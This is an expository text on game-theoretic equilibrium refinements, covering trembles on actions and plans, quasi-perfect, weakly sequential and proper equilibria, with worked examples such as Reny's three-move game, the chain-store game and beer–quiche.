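Floors of 0.01 for L and R and 0.0001 for (R, l1) and (R, r1) in van Damme's game show how this removes a player's fear of their own slips. If player 1 chooses R as rarely as possible, a slip to r1 follows R at least once in 100 times. But any probability player 1 shifts from L to R can all go to (R, l1), because (R, r1) already has its minimum. The shifted probability earns exactly 1 per unit, compared with 1 − β from L. Player 1 therefore raises r(R) to 0.99 and keeps r(R, r1) at 0.0001, so a slip follows R only about once in 10,000 times. Under Selten's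 floors, choosing R more often would make slips to r1 more common in the same proportion.

Gatti and colleagues prove that, in an equilibrium of such a game, a player gives sc more than its floor probability only if c belongs to a best continuation against the others' perturbed behaviour. Suppose c keeps a positive probability b(c) in the limit. For each ε, r(sc) is r(s) times the probability of c, and r(s) is at least ℓ(ε, s). So when ε is small, r(sc) is at least about b(c) × ℓ(ε, s), which exceeds ℓ(ε, sc) for small enough ε because ℓ(ε, sc)/ℓ(ε, s) goes to zero. Therefore c belongs to a best continuation for all small ε, as quasi-perfection requires.

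The proof would fail if the ratio did not vanish. With minimum probabilities of ε on R and ε/2 on (R, r1), a player who chose R only by mistake would then have to choose r1 at least half the time, however small ε became.

For the converse, Gatti and colleagues start with a quasi-perfect equilibrium and the fully mixed profiles that support it. They replace ε with ε^k, where k is the length of the longest sequence, to leave enough room between the floors. They then set the floor of each sequence whose last move the equilibrium doesn't use to that sequence's probability in the profile, and give the other sequences smaller floors. The quasi-perfect equilibria are therefore exactly the limits of equilibria of these perturbed games.

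Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen had earlier used the special case in which the floor is ε to the power of the sequence's length. Every equilibrium this yields is quasi-perfect, but it misses some quasi-perfect equilibria. Gatti and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which player 1 picks A, B or E. Picking E ends the game. After picking A, player 1 also picks C or D. Player 2 then chooses a or b, knowing only that player 1 did not pick E.

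| | Player 2 plans a | Player 2 plans b |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A, then D | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| E | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

Player 2's choice matters to player 2 only if player 1 slipped to B or to (A, D). With floors based on length and ε = 0.01, B has probability 0.01 and (A, D) only 0.0001, so player 2 prefers b. Player 1 then gets about 2 from A followed by C, so player 1 picks E, which gives 3. But the game also has quasi-perfect equilibria in which player 1 picks A and C, player 2 replies with a, and player 1 gets 4. These equilibria require a slip to (A, D) to be at least as likely as a slip to B. The general floors permit this, for example by setting both floors to ε², because B does not extend A, so the ratio rule does not apply to them.

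After s, the minimum probability of action c is ℓ(ε, s c)/r(s). This minimum depends on how often the player makes the moves in s, so these perturbed games do not meet Selten's definition, which fixes each action's minimum probability in advance.

### Why three players need fractions

Gatti and colleagues also asked how complicated the floors have to be. Any quasi-perfect equilibrium has supporting trembles that are rational functions (ratios of polynomials) of ε. Polynomial floors are enough for two-player games with chance moves, but not for games with three or more players.

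The difference appears in a game where player 1 chooses A or B and, after A, player 2 chooses C or D. C ends the game, which players 1 and 2 both want. Player 3 moves after B or D without knowing which was played. Player 3 gets 1 for playing a after D or b after B, and 0 for the wrong choice. In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, player 1 chooses A, player 2 chooses C, and player 3 plans to play a or b with probability 1/2 each.

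Player 3 will mix along the way only if the two slips are exactly as likely as each other. If player 1 slips to B with probability f and player 2 slips to D with probability g, this means

f = (1 − f)g, or g = f / (1 − f).

If f = ε, then g must be ε/(1 − ε), which is a rational function but not a polynomial. No other polynomial f gives a polynomial g either. If both were polynomials, the degree of (1 − f)g would be the sum of their degrees. It must also equal the degree of f, so g would be constant. Since g goes to zero, that constant would be zero, but floors must be positive.

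With only two players, one can clear the denominators by multiplying the vanishing part of every probability by the product of all the denominators, which is close to 1 for small ε. Every probability then becomes a polynomial in ε, and the same continuations remain optimal. The difference in expected payoff between two continuations is linear in the probabilities of the opponent's sequences, because there is only one opponent and nature's probabilities are fixed. This difference is a constant K plus a remainder that vanishes with ε, and the change multiplies only the remainder. If K is not zero, its sign determines which continuation is better for small ε. If K is zero, the sign of the remainder determines it, and multiplying the remainder by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

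With three players, expected payoffs contain products of two opponents' slip probabilities, and the same rescaling distorts them. Multiplying both slip probabilities in the example by 1 − ε gives f = ε − ε² and g = ε. At ε = 0.1, play reaches player 3 through B with probability 0.09 and through D with probability 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.091. Player 3 then strictly prefers a and no longer mixes.

### Doubting yourself, but less

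Players who completely ignore their own possible future mistakes can take needless risks. Blume and Meier illustrate this with a one-player game in which the player can take a payoff of 1 immediately, or continue and then choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. Continuing and then choosing 1 is quasi-perfect, because a player who is certain not to make a mistake later loses nothing by waiting. Blume and Meier find this odd, because if mistakes are possible at all, the player has no reason to risk one when the best payoff is available immediately.

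Continuing is weakly dominated in the agent normal form, because the first agent gets 1 by stopping and might get 0 by leaving the decision to the second agent. It is not weakly dominated in the normal form, where the plan "continue, then choose 1" gives 1 for certain.

Blume and Meier therefore let players allow for their own slips, but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' slips. They use two sets of trembles, η and ξ. Each agent best responds as if other players slip according to η and the same player's other agents slip according to ξ. First ξ goes to zero with η fixed, and then η goes to zero. They call the limits perfect quasi-perfect equilibria and prove that every finite game with perfect recall has one.

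In van Damme's game, suppose player 1 slips with probability ξ and player 2 with probability η. L gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 − η and R gives 1 − ξ, so player 1 picks R when ξ is below η. If η goes to zero faster than ξ, L eventually gives the higher payoff. The one-player game has no opponents, so any positive ξ makes the player stop at once. The following table compares the three concepts.

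| | Van Damme's game | One-player game | Voting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | L or R | Stop at once | At least one player votes for the other |
| Quasi-perfect | R | Stop or continue | Both vote for themselves |
| Perfect quasi-perfect | R | Stop at once | Both vote for themselves |

The construction drops the assumption that the players agree on how likely each slip is. Each of the two players considers their own slips far less likely than the other's. In return, every perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium is quasi-perfect and uses only strategies that are undominated in both the normal form and the agent normal form. Blume and Meier know of no other equilibrium concept with both properties.

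Despite its name, a perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium need not be perfect in Selten's sense. In the voting game, no profile is both perfect and quasi-perfect, so no concept that selects an equilibrium in every game can refine both.

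## Is a surprising move an accident or a sign of an irrational player?

When someone makes a move that the equilibrium rules out, the next player has to predict what that person will do later. The person will probably play well if the move was an accident, but may make more bad moves if they play badly in general. Trembles on single actions and trembles on complete plans give different predictions, which can lead to different outcomes.

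Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, uses a three-move game to illustrate the problem. Player 1 moves first and last, and player 2 moves in between. At each move, the player can stop the game or continue.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | 2 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 stops at the last move | 0 | 0 |
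| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

The players' interests coincide, and backward induction leads to the best outcome for both. Player 1 continues at the last move to get 3 instead of 0, so player 2 continues, and so player 1 continues at the start. But the game has another Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 plans to stop at both moves and player 2 plans to stop. Player 1 gets 2 and would get only 1 by continuing at the start, and player 2 can't gain by changing plans because the game ends before player 2 moves.

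Player 2's plan to stop makes sense only if player 1, after continuing once, would give up 3 points at the end. Every information set in this game has a single decision point, so player 2 knows exactly what has happened and is uncertain only about what player 1 will do next.

### A slip or a bad plan

Suppose every action must be played with a probability of at least 0.01, its floor. At the last move, player 1 continues with probability 0.99, so player 2 expects 2.97 from continuing and 1 from stopping. Player 2 therefore continues as often as possible, and player 1 expects about 2.95 from continuing at the start. Both players intend to continue, and their payoffs approach 3 as the floors shrink. The floors' relative sizes don't matter, because a slip at the first move doesn't make a slip at the last move more likely.

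Floors on complete plans can link the two moves. In a sequence of perturbed games from Dilmé, player 1 follows the plan "continue, then stop" with probability at least 1/n, and every other plan of either player has a floor of 1/n². Suppose player 1 otherwise intends to stop at once. When player 2 has to move, the chance that player 1 will continue at the end is

(1/n²) / (1/n + 1/n²) = 1/(n + 1).

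Player 2 then expects 3/(n + 1) from continuing, which is at most 1 when n is at least 2, so stopping is optimal for player 2. If player 2 continues with only the minimum probability of 1/n², player 1 expects at most 1 + 2/n² from continuing. This is less than 2, so stopping at once is optimal for player 1, and the outcome in which both get 2 remains as n grows.

The outcome in which both players get 3 also survives under the same sequence of trembles. If player 1 intends to continue both times, a player 1 who has continued once will almost certainly continue again, so player 2 continues too. These trembles allow both outcomes, whereas trembles on actions allow only one.

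Giving every plan the same minimum probability wouldn't preserve the lower payoff. Half of the players who continued by mistake would continue again at the end, so player 2 would expect 1.5 from continuing. Player 2 will stop only if "continue, then stop" is at least twice as likely as "continue both times".

### Can the deviant still choose?

The cause of the difference is easier to see with deviant sets. Suppose that before play, with probability ε, nature restricts player 1 to the two plans that begin by continuing, and with probability δ, to the single plan "continue, then stop". Otherwise player 1 can choose any plan. Player 2 also trembles, so play sometimes reaches the last move.

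A player 1 who is confined to continuing at the first move can still choose what to do at the last one. Player 2 might tremble and continue, so play can reach that last move. Continuing both times therefore gives player 1 a strictly higher expected payoff than continuing and then stopping, so player 1 chooses to continue both times. If player 2 never trembled and always stopped, both plans would yield 1 and player 1 might pick either.

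Now suppose the free player 1 stops at once. When player 2 has to move, player 1 is either the confined player, who will continue again, or the one held to the bad plan. Player 2 therefore expects

3ε / (ε + δ)

from continuing and 1 from stopping. Stopping is optimal if 3ε ≤ ε + δ, or

δ ≥ 2ε.

If δ is smaller than 2ε, player 2 strictly prefers to continue. This holds even if the free player 1 sometimes continues at the start, because he then also continues at the end, which makes continuing even better for player 2. So player 2 continues as often as possible, and the free player 1 does too. The outcome in which both get 2 therefore survives only if δ is at least 2ε.

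When δ > 2ε, the perturbed game also has a mixed equilibrium. The free player continues with a total probability of δ/2 − ε, which makes player 2 indifferent, and player 2 continues half the time, which makes the free player indifferent. As the trembles vanish, player 1 again stops at once.

The table below compares the trembles, assuming that player 1 stops at once when free to do so. It uses a floor of 0.01 for trembles on actions and n = 100 for Dilmé's sequence.

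| Tremble | Chance that player 1 continues at the end | Player 2's expected payoff from continuing | Can the outcome 2, 2 survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors on actions | 0.99 | 2.97 | No |
| Equal floors on plans | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Dilmé's floors on plans | about 0.01 | about 0.03 | Yes |
| Deviant sets with δ = ε | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Deviant sets with δ = 3ε | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |

A deviant who must continue but can otherwise optimise acts like a player who slipped once. If the deviant must instead follow the whole plan "continue, then stop", the first bad move predicts another, as it would with an irrational type. An analyst who uses deviant sets therefore has to decide how much choice the deviants keep, as well as how rare they are.

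### Equilibria that allow for irrational deviators

Reny argues that it is hard to justify expecting rational play in a part of the game that players can reach only by violating rationality. He proposes weakly sequential equilibrium, which keeps the consistency condition on beliefs but requires each player's continuation to be optimal only at information sets that the player's own strategy allows play to reach.

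In the three-move game, player 1's plan to stop at once prevents play from reaching the last move, so player 1's choice there need not be optimal. Player 2's choice has to be optimal, because player 2 has done nothing to prevent play from reaching player 2's move. If player 1's strategy is to stop at the last move, then stopping is player 2's best reply, and the outcome with a payoff of 2 for each player passes the test.

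Weakly sequential equilibrium rules out the empty threat in the entry game. Only the entrant can keep the incumbent from having to respond, so the incumbent's response must be optimal. The entrant may have made a mistake, but that is no reason to expect the incumbent to make one. More generally, Dilmé notes that weakly sequential and sequential equilibria lead to the same outcomes if no player moves more than once along any path.

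Cao and Dang (2025) note in *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium* that Govindan and Wilson built a theory of forward induction on Reny's concept. In forward induction, players try to explain a surprising move as part of a sensible plan. Reny proposed further restrictions on what players may believe about a deviator. The weakest is that deviators maximise expected utility, which seems enough to restore the better outcome in the three-move game. "Continue, then stop" yields at most 1, so no belief makes it better than stopping at once. A deviator who maximises expected utility must therefore intend to continue both times, and player 2 should continue as well.

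Dilmé connects Reny's weakly sequential equilibrium to trembles. He defines a sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies as a limit of Nash equilibria of games in which payoffs are slightly perturbed and each complete plan has a minimum probability that shrinks to zero. Kreps and Wilson characterised sequential equilibrium the same way, but with minimum probabilities on actions instead of plans. In October 2025 Dilmé proved that his equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as Reny's.

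The proof resembles the one for sequential equilibrium. Setting minimum probabilities for plans ensures that choices are optimal exactly where Reny requires them to be, and small payoff bonuses make the plans used in a weakly sequential equilibrium exactly optimal.

Beliefs about past moves cannot describe the disagreement in the three-move game, so Dilmé also gives a version in which beliefs are about plans. Before play, player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop. After player 1 continues, player 2 becomes certain that player 1's plan was "continue, then stop". The trembles with probabilities 1/n and 1/n² produce even this extreme change of mind.

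For generic payoffs, sequential equilibria in mixed strategies coincide with normal-form perfect equilibria. Dilmé proves this with Blume and Zame's argument, which also works when the probabilities refer to plans. So for generic payoffs, every outcome of a perfect equilibrium in the tree is also an outcome of a normal-form perfect equilibrium. The converse fails in the three-move game. Its payoffs have no ties between end points, and plan trembles would still support the lower payoff if the payoffs changed slightly.

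### Doubts about payoffs

An apparently irrational player may simply have unusual payoffs. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, use this idea to ask which equilibria an analyst can safely reject. They suppose that nature chooses among several versions of a game, with the original payoffs almost certain. In one construction, each player is usually "sane" but has a small chance of being "crazy", with payoffs that make a particular plan best throughout the game. For instance, they give a crazy player a payoff of minus the number of times they depart from the plan.

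The effect depends on what players know about one another. In a game structured like the entry game, suppose fighting has a small chance of being profitable for the incumbent, and only the entrant knows whether it is. If the entrant enters only when fighting is profitable, the incumbent should respond to entry by fighting. Fudenberg and colleagues show that doubts of this general kind can support every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

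They then assume that players have private information only about their own payoffs and that this information is independent across players. The incumbent now learns nothing from entry about whether fighting is profitable, so the threat fails. With small technical qualifications, the equilibria that survive are those that are perfect in the normal form. Some of them are not subgame perfect, because a player who has deviated once may well deviate again. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that Selten used the agent normal form to rule out this link between one player's mistakes.

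Dilmé obtains a similar result from purification, John Harsanyi's 1973 explanation of why players might seem to randomise. Each player's payoffs vary slightly at random, and only that player knows the exact values. Almost every version of the player then has one best plan, but the other players don't know which version they face, so the player's choice looks to them like a mixed strategy. An equilibrium is purifiable if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the random variation disappears.

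Harsanyi's method supports every Nash equilibrium if the analyst can vary each cell of the payoff table separately. In the entry game, varying the cells separately could break the tie between the incumbent's two plans after Out. Dilmé instead varies the payoffs at end points, which preserves the tie. He proves that the purifiable equilibria are then exactly the sequential equilibria in mixed strategies.

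In the three-move game, payoff variation can produce the same behavior as deviant sets. Suppose that with probability 0.01 only player 1's payoff from stopping at once changes, falling from 2 to −1. Player 1 then continues both times. With probability 0.03, that payoff falls in the same way and the payoff from stopping at the end rises from 0 to 4, so player 1 continues and later stops. If player 1 otherwise stops at once, player 2 expects 3 × 0.01/0.04 = 0.75 from continuing and therefore stops. The calculations are the same as for the deviant sets, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.03. Harsanyi's setting requires a continuous distribution, so each case stands for a small range of payoffs.

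In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) also require the variation to be independent across a player's end points. They study games with generic payoffs in which players observe every earlier move. If each player moves at most once along any path, only the backward-induction profile is purifiable, and it is purifiable under every such pattern of vanishing variation. If someone moves more than once, profiles that are not subgame perfect can also be purifiable.

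In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. Each player prefers stopping to letting the other stop next, so the backward induction solution is to stop at once, even though both would gain if play continued long enough. If player 1 unexpectedly continues, player 2 cannot conclude that player 1 will probably follow backward induction later, even when the variation in payoffs is tiny and independent. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe show that backward induction becomes the only purifiable profile in this game if the payoff variation has the same distribution at all of a player's end points.

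The three-move game helps explain why it matters that the payoff disturbances have the same distribution. Stopping at once is worthwhile for player 1 only if player 2 continues at most half the time. In that case, player 1 gains from continuing and then stopping only if a disturbance raises the payoff from stopping at the end to at least 3. But player 1 will continue, both at the start and at the end, if a disturbance raises player 1's payoff when player 2 stops from 1 to a little above 2. With identical distributions, an increase of 3 can't be more likely than an increase of 1. Player 2 would stop only if the first disturbance were twice as likely as the second.

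Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, show that when players have slight doubts about one another's payoffs, rationality alone can justify one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. In the entry game, the first round removes Fight, which makes Out strictly worse than Enter, so only the credible equilibrium remains.

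In the three-move game, the first round removes "continue, then stop". Player 2's plan to stop is then weakly dominated, since it gives the same payoff if player 1 stops at once and a lower one if player 1 continues both times. But the procedure no longer allows the analyst to delete a plan for being weakly dominated. Both stopping at once and continuing to the end remain possible, so by this standard, rationality doesn't determine the outcome.

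### After ten mistakes in a row

Van Damme describes backward induction as the assumption that players will pursue their future goals rationally "no matter what happened in the past". Perfect equilibrium makes this assumption workable by treating each mistake as independent of earlier ones. But a long series of mistakes is harder to dismiss as accidental than a single one.

Before Kreps and Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium, Rosenthal (1981) asked in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* whether a player should ignore clear evidence that the opponent is not following any Nash equilibrium. Ken Binmore raised a similar objection in 1987.

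Rosenthal also doubted that people rely completely on each other's rationality even when they have seen no mistakes. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure payment and letting a sensible stranger decide the outcome. The stranger could give them $1 million and keep $1, or leave both with nothing. People invariably said they would accept some sure amount below $1 million instead.

He proposed treating other players' moves like chance events, with probabilities that depend on the stakes. In his version of the centipede game, a player chooses the better action with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the payoff difference. At the last move, stopping is better by 1, so the player stops with probability 0.9. One move earlier, the other player gets 8 from stopping and expects 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 from continuing, so the chance of stopping falls to 0.78. It is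 about 0.64 one move before that, and far enough back, players continue for certain.

In Rosenthal's model, players' errors are independent from move to move, as in Selten's, but they don't shrink to zero. They can therefore overturn backward induction in a long game even if no player is irrational throughout.

Selten himself showed how implausible backward induction can look in a long game. In his 1978 chain-store game, a firm has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential entrant in each. The entrants decide in turn and can see what happened in earlier towns. An entrant gets 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the chain accommodates it, and 0 if it enters and the chain fights. The chain gets 5, 2 and 0 in these cases, and its total payoff is the sum across towns.

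In the last town the chain has no reason to fight, so the last entrant enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Every entrant enters, the chain always accommodates, and it earns 40. If fighting the first five entrants deterred the other fifteen, the chain would earn 75. Selten found such deterrence plausible, but, as Trockel (1986) notes, the formal analysis doesn't support it. Selten called this conflict the chain-store paradox.

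Suppose the chain has fought ten entrants in a row. According to perfect equilibrium, the eleventh should attribute this to ten separate slips and expect the chain to accommodate. If each slip has a probability of 0.01, ten in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Now suppose that, before play, the entrants had thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the chain always fights. After ten fights, that explanation would be about 10¹⁴ times as likely as ten slips. An entrant who still expected the chain to accommodate would be ignoring overwhelming evidence. The objection seems right here, although it depends on the entrants having some alternative explanation in mind from the start.

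### A small, fixed chance of a tough firm

One reply is to include that alternative in the game. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) add a small chance that the firm is tough, meaning it prefers fighting to accommodating. They keep this chance fixed and look for a sequential equilibrium, so players can learn about the firm from its actions.

In their version, an entrant gets 0 by staying out, b if the firm accommodates and b − 1 if it fights, with b between 0 and 1. An ordinary firm gets a > 1 if the entrant stays out, 0 if it accommodates and −1 if it fights. When n entrants are left, including the one now deciding, that entrant stays out if p, the current probability that the firm is tough, is above bⁿ and enters if p is below bⁿ.

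The threshold for the last entrant is b, because an ordinary firm never fights at the end. Earlier entrants need less evidence to stay out, since an ordinary firm may fight them to look tough. p does not change as long as nobody enters. If the firm accommodates, p falls to zero and every later entrant comes in.

For example, let b = 1/2 and let p start at 1/10. The third-last entrant is the first to enter, because 1/10 is below 1/8. An ordinary firm then fights with probability 1/3. If it does, p rises to

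0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 1/4,

which leaves the next entrant exactly indifferent. The following table shows how many entrants stay out for different starting probabilities.

| Initial chance that the firm is tough | Entrants deterred out of 20 | Entrants deterred out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 97 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 81 |

Even a one-in-a-million doubt about the incumbent's rationality deters most potential entrants if there are enough of them. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise find that fighting early entrants can be rational when it builds a reputation that keeps others away.

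This result requires the doubt to stay fixed while the game gets longer. If the number of entrants stays at 20 and the doubt shrinks to zero, the doubt eventually falls below 1/2²⁰, and then even the first entrant enters. When the doubt is one in a billion, an ordinary firm fights the first entrant with a probability of only about 0.05%, so play almost always follows backward induction. If the firm did fight, however, the next entrant would stay out with probability 1/a, so even a vanishing doubt changes what happens after a surprise.

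Fudenberg and colleagues note that vanishing doubts in a fixed game can only select among the original game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, while a fixed doubt in a long enough game can also produce other outcomes.

Adding types is a good answer to the chain-store objection because the analyst has to state what irrational players would do and how likely they are. It also works in the three-move game. If there is a fixed 1% chance that player 1 is the type who continues and then stops, and ordinary slips are much rarer, player 2 can reasonably stop after a surprising move. The ordinary player 1 then stops at once, as in the plan-tremble equilibrium. But this supports Reny's view that backward induction needs more than ordinary rationality. The analyst must also assume that such types are absent, or at least much less likely than slips.

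### Does common knowledge of rationality help?

A defender of backward induction might instead assume that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that they know it, and so on. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, proves that Player 1 stops at once in the centipede game if the players have this common knowledge at the start, even if it covers only their rationality at moves they actually reach.

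The result does not depend on what players should think after a mistake. Given what the players commonly know, there is a latest point at which the game could end. If that point comes after the first move, whoever moves just before it knows that continuing will lead the other player to stop, which is worse for the mover than stopping immediately. A rational player would therefore stop earlier, so the latest possible end can only be the first move.

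This argument does not work in the three-move game. If player 1 expects player 2 to stop, it is rational for player 1 to stop at once, which ends the game. Both players can therefore get 2 even if every move that is reached is rational. Aumann's 1995 theorem gets the backward-induction outcome in games like this one by assuming common knowledge of a stronger kind of rationality, which also covers moves that are never reached. These include player 1's last move after an irrational first one, so the theorem doesn't help persuade anyone who doubts that rationality would persist.

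Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that players who all begin with a common belief in rationality may still rationally depart from subgame perfection if that belief can break down during play. A surprising move may cause this breakdown.

### Perturbations that are not mistakes

Another reply is that trembles need not represent mistakes. Myerson and Reny stress this distinction and refer to Kreps and Wilson's original discussion of the beliefs behind sequential equilibrium, in which a player has a ranked list of alternative hypotheses and moves down it whenever events contradict the current one.

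Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, show that any sequence of trembles in a finite game has a subsequence that corresponds to such a ranked list of theories. In Dilmé's sequence for the three-move game, player 2's main theory is that player 1 stops at once. The second is "continue, then stop", and the third divides the remaining probability equally between the other two plans. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are these theories, player 1's mixed strategy is

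(1 − r)p₁ + r[(1 − s)p₂ + sp₃],

where r = 1/n + 2/n² and s = 2/(n + 2). Both r and s go to zero, so each theory becomes negligible compared with the one before it. When player 1 continues, player 2 drops the main theory and adopts the second. Nobody has to make a mistake for this to happen. Player 2 only needs to have another theory ready.

Van Damme's objection to sequential rationality still applies, because player 2 would have to abandon player 1's original strategy to explain the first move, then use that same strategy to predict player 1's last move. If every complete plan must instead be played with at least some minimum probability, player 2 can use the same theory to explain the first move and predict the last.

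## How do the relative sizes of the trembles decide which equilibrium survives?

Even when trembles apply only to single actions, the outcome they support can depend on which trembles are rarer. The standard example is the beer–quiche game from Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. Player 2 sees player 1's breakfast but not whether player 1 is strong or weak, and then fights or runs.

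Player 1's strong type prefers beer and the weak type prefers quiche. Each type gets 1 for its preferred breakfast and 2 more for avoiding a fight. Player 2 gets 1 for fighting a weak opponent or not fighting a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong type has beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong type has quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Weak type has beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
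| Weak type has quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

In the quiche outcome, both types have quiche and player 2 runs. Player 2 learns nothing from the breakfast, so still thinks player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and prefers to run. The weak type gets 3 and the strong type gets 2. But the strong type would get 3 from beer if player 2 also ran after beer, so the quiche outcome is an equilibrium only if player 2 fights after beer at least half the time.

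Suppose the weak type has beer by mistake with probability w, and the strong type with probability s. After seeing beer, player 2 believes

P(weak | beer) = 0.1w / (0.1w + 0.9s).

Fighting is optimal if this is at least 1/2, which means w ≥ 9s. The weak type has to tremble at least nine times as often as the strong type, because strong types are nine times as common.

With the earlier slip probabilities, w = 1/(n + 1) and s = 1/(n + 1)², the chance that a beer drinker is weak is (n + 1)/(n + 10). Dilmé also swaps the two probabilities, which makes the chance 1/(9n + 10).

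| n | P(weak given beer) if the weak type slips more | P(weak given beer) if the strong type slips more |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.012 |
| 99 | 0.917 | 0.0011 |
| 999 | 0.991 | 0.00011 |

If the weak type slips more often, player 2 fights after beer once n is above 8. The strong type then gets about 2 from quiche and 1 from beer, so both types intend to have quiche. The quiche outcome is therefore perfect as well as sequential.

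If the strong type slips to beer more often than the weak type, player 2 responds to beer by running, so the strong type switches to beer and gets about 3. The weak type could prevent this only by having beer nine times as often as the strong type, which would mean choosing it deliberately. In the game with A, B and C, player 1 was willing to add deliberate deviations to accidental ones. Here the weak type is not, because it gets about 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer, so the quiche outcome does not survive.

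The beer outcome, in which both types have beer and player 2 runs, survives under every pattern of slips. Player 2 must fight after quiche at least half the time, since otherwise the weak type would switch to quiche. If the weak type slips to quiche at least nine times as often as the strong type, player 2 is willing to fight. If it slips less often than that, the weak type deliberately has quiche just often enough to make its total nine times the strong type's, and player 2 fights about half the time, which leaves the weak type indifferent between beer and quiche.

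### Equal mistakes and costly mistakes

The quiche outcome is perfect because Selten's definition lets the analyst choose any convenient pattern of trembles. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Selten limited that choice with uniformly perfect equilibrium, which makes all mistakes equally likely. In the beer–quiche game, w then equals s. A beer drinker is therefore weak with probability 0.1, so player 2 runs, and only the beer outcome remains.

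Roger Myerson instead assumed that, of two mistakes, the one that lowers a player's payoff more is much rarer. In the game below, from his *Refinements of the Nash Equilibrium Concept* (1978), both players choose at the same time. *Computational Game Theory* (Dán, 2025) uses it to teach the difference between Nash and perfect equilibrium.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
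| M | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| B | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

The pure-strategy Nash equilibria are (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). (B, R) is not perfect, because M is never worse than B and sometimes better. To test (M, C), suppose player 2 intends C but slips to L with probability l and to R with probability r. Player 1's expected payoff is l − 9r from T and −7r from M, so M is optimal if r is at least l/2. The game is symmetric, so the same condition applies to player 2. Equal slip probabilities satisfy this condition, so (M, C) is uniformly perfect.

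If player 1 plays M, trembling to L barely lowers player 2's payoff, while trembling to R lowers it by about 7. Yet (M, C) depends on the strange worry that R might be at least half as likely as L, which is why player 1 avoids T. This bad equilibrium is perfect only because the game includes B and R, two bad strategies that neither player intends to use. Without them, T would be at least as good as M against every strategy of player 2.

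Myerson's definition rules this out. A fully mixed profile σ is ε-proper if, for every player i and every two plans a and b,

if u_i(a, σ_−i) < u_i(b, σ_−i), then σ_i(a) ≤ ε × σ_i(b).

Here u_i(a, σ_−i) is player i's expected payoff from a when the others follow σ. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. In the example, r can be at most εl, so T is better than M and only (T, L) is proper. Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect. *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria* (Kim, 2014) treats properness as one case of a more general approach that allows only trembles with a certain property.

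Proper equilibria also avoid the problem with trembles on complete plans. When two plans allow play to reach an information set and differ only in the action there, the plan with the worse action has a lower expected payoff, because trembles give that set positive probability. Properness then requires that plan to be much rarer. Summing over all such pairs shows that the worse action's probability at that information set goes to zero. As van Damme explains, a proper equilibrium of the normal form therefore gives a quasi-perfect outcome, which is also sequential, in every tree with that normal form. In Reny's three-move game, for example, "continue, then stop" must be much rarer than "continue both times", so properness rules out the outcome in which both players get 2.

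The quiche outcome is proper, however, because properness compares player 1's plans by their expected payoffs before player 1 learns their type. Suppose player 2 fights after beer and runs after quiche. The weak type then loses 3 by having beer, and the strong type loses only 1. But a plan in which only the weak type has beer has an expected loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, while a plan in which only the strong type has beer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The weak type's mistake is therefore much more likely, even though that type loses more from it, so player 2 fights after beer.

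If the chance of a weak type were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the losses would be 0.9 and 0.7, and the quiche outcome would no longer be proper. It seems odd that making weak types more common would convince player 2 that a beer drinker is strong.

### Explaining a surprise by a sensible plan

Forward induction gives another reason to treat some deviations as more likely than others. In an example from van Damme, player 1 can either take a certain payoff of 2, which leaves player 2 with 0, or play a game in which both players simultaneously choose whether to insist or yield.

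| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes the 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 plays and insists | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays and yields | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the 2 because player 2 would insist. This equilibrium is proper. Given that player 2 insists, "play and yield" gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and "play and insist" gives 0, so "play and yield" is the smaller mistake and, in a proper equilibrium, much more likely. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to yield, and insists.

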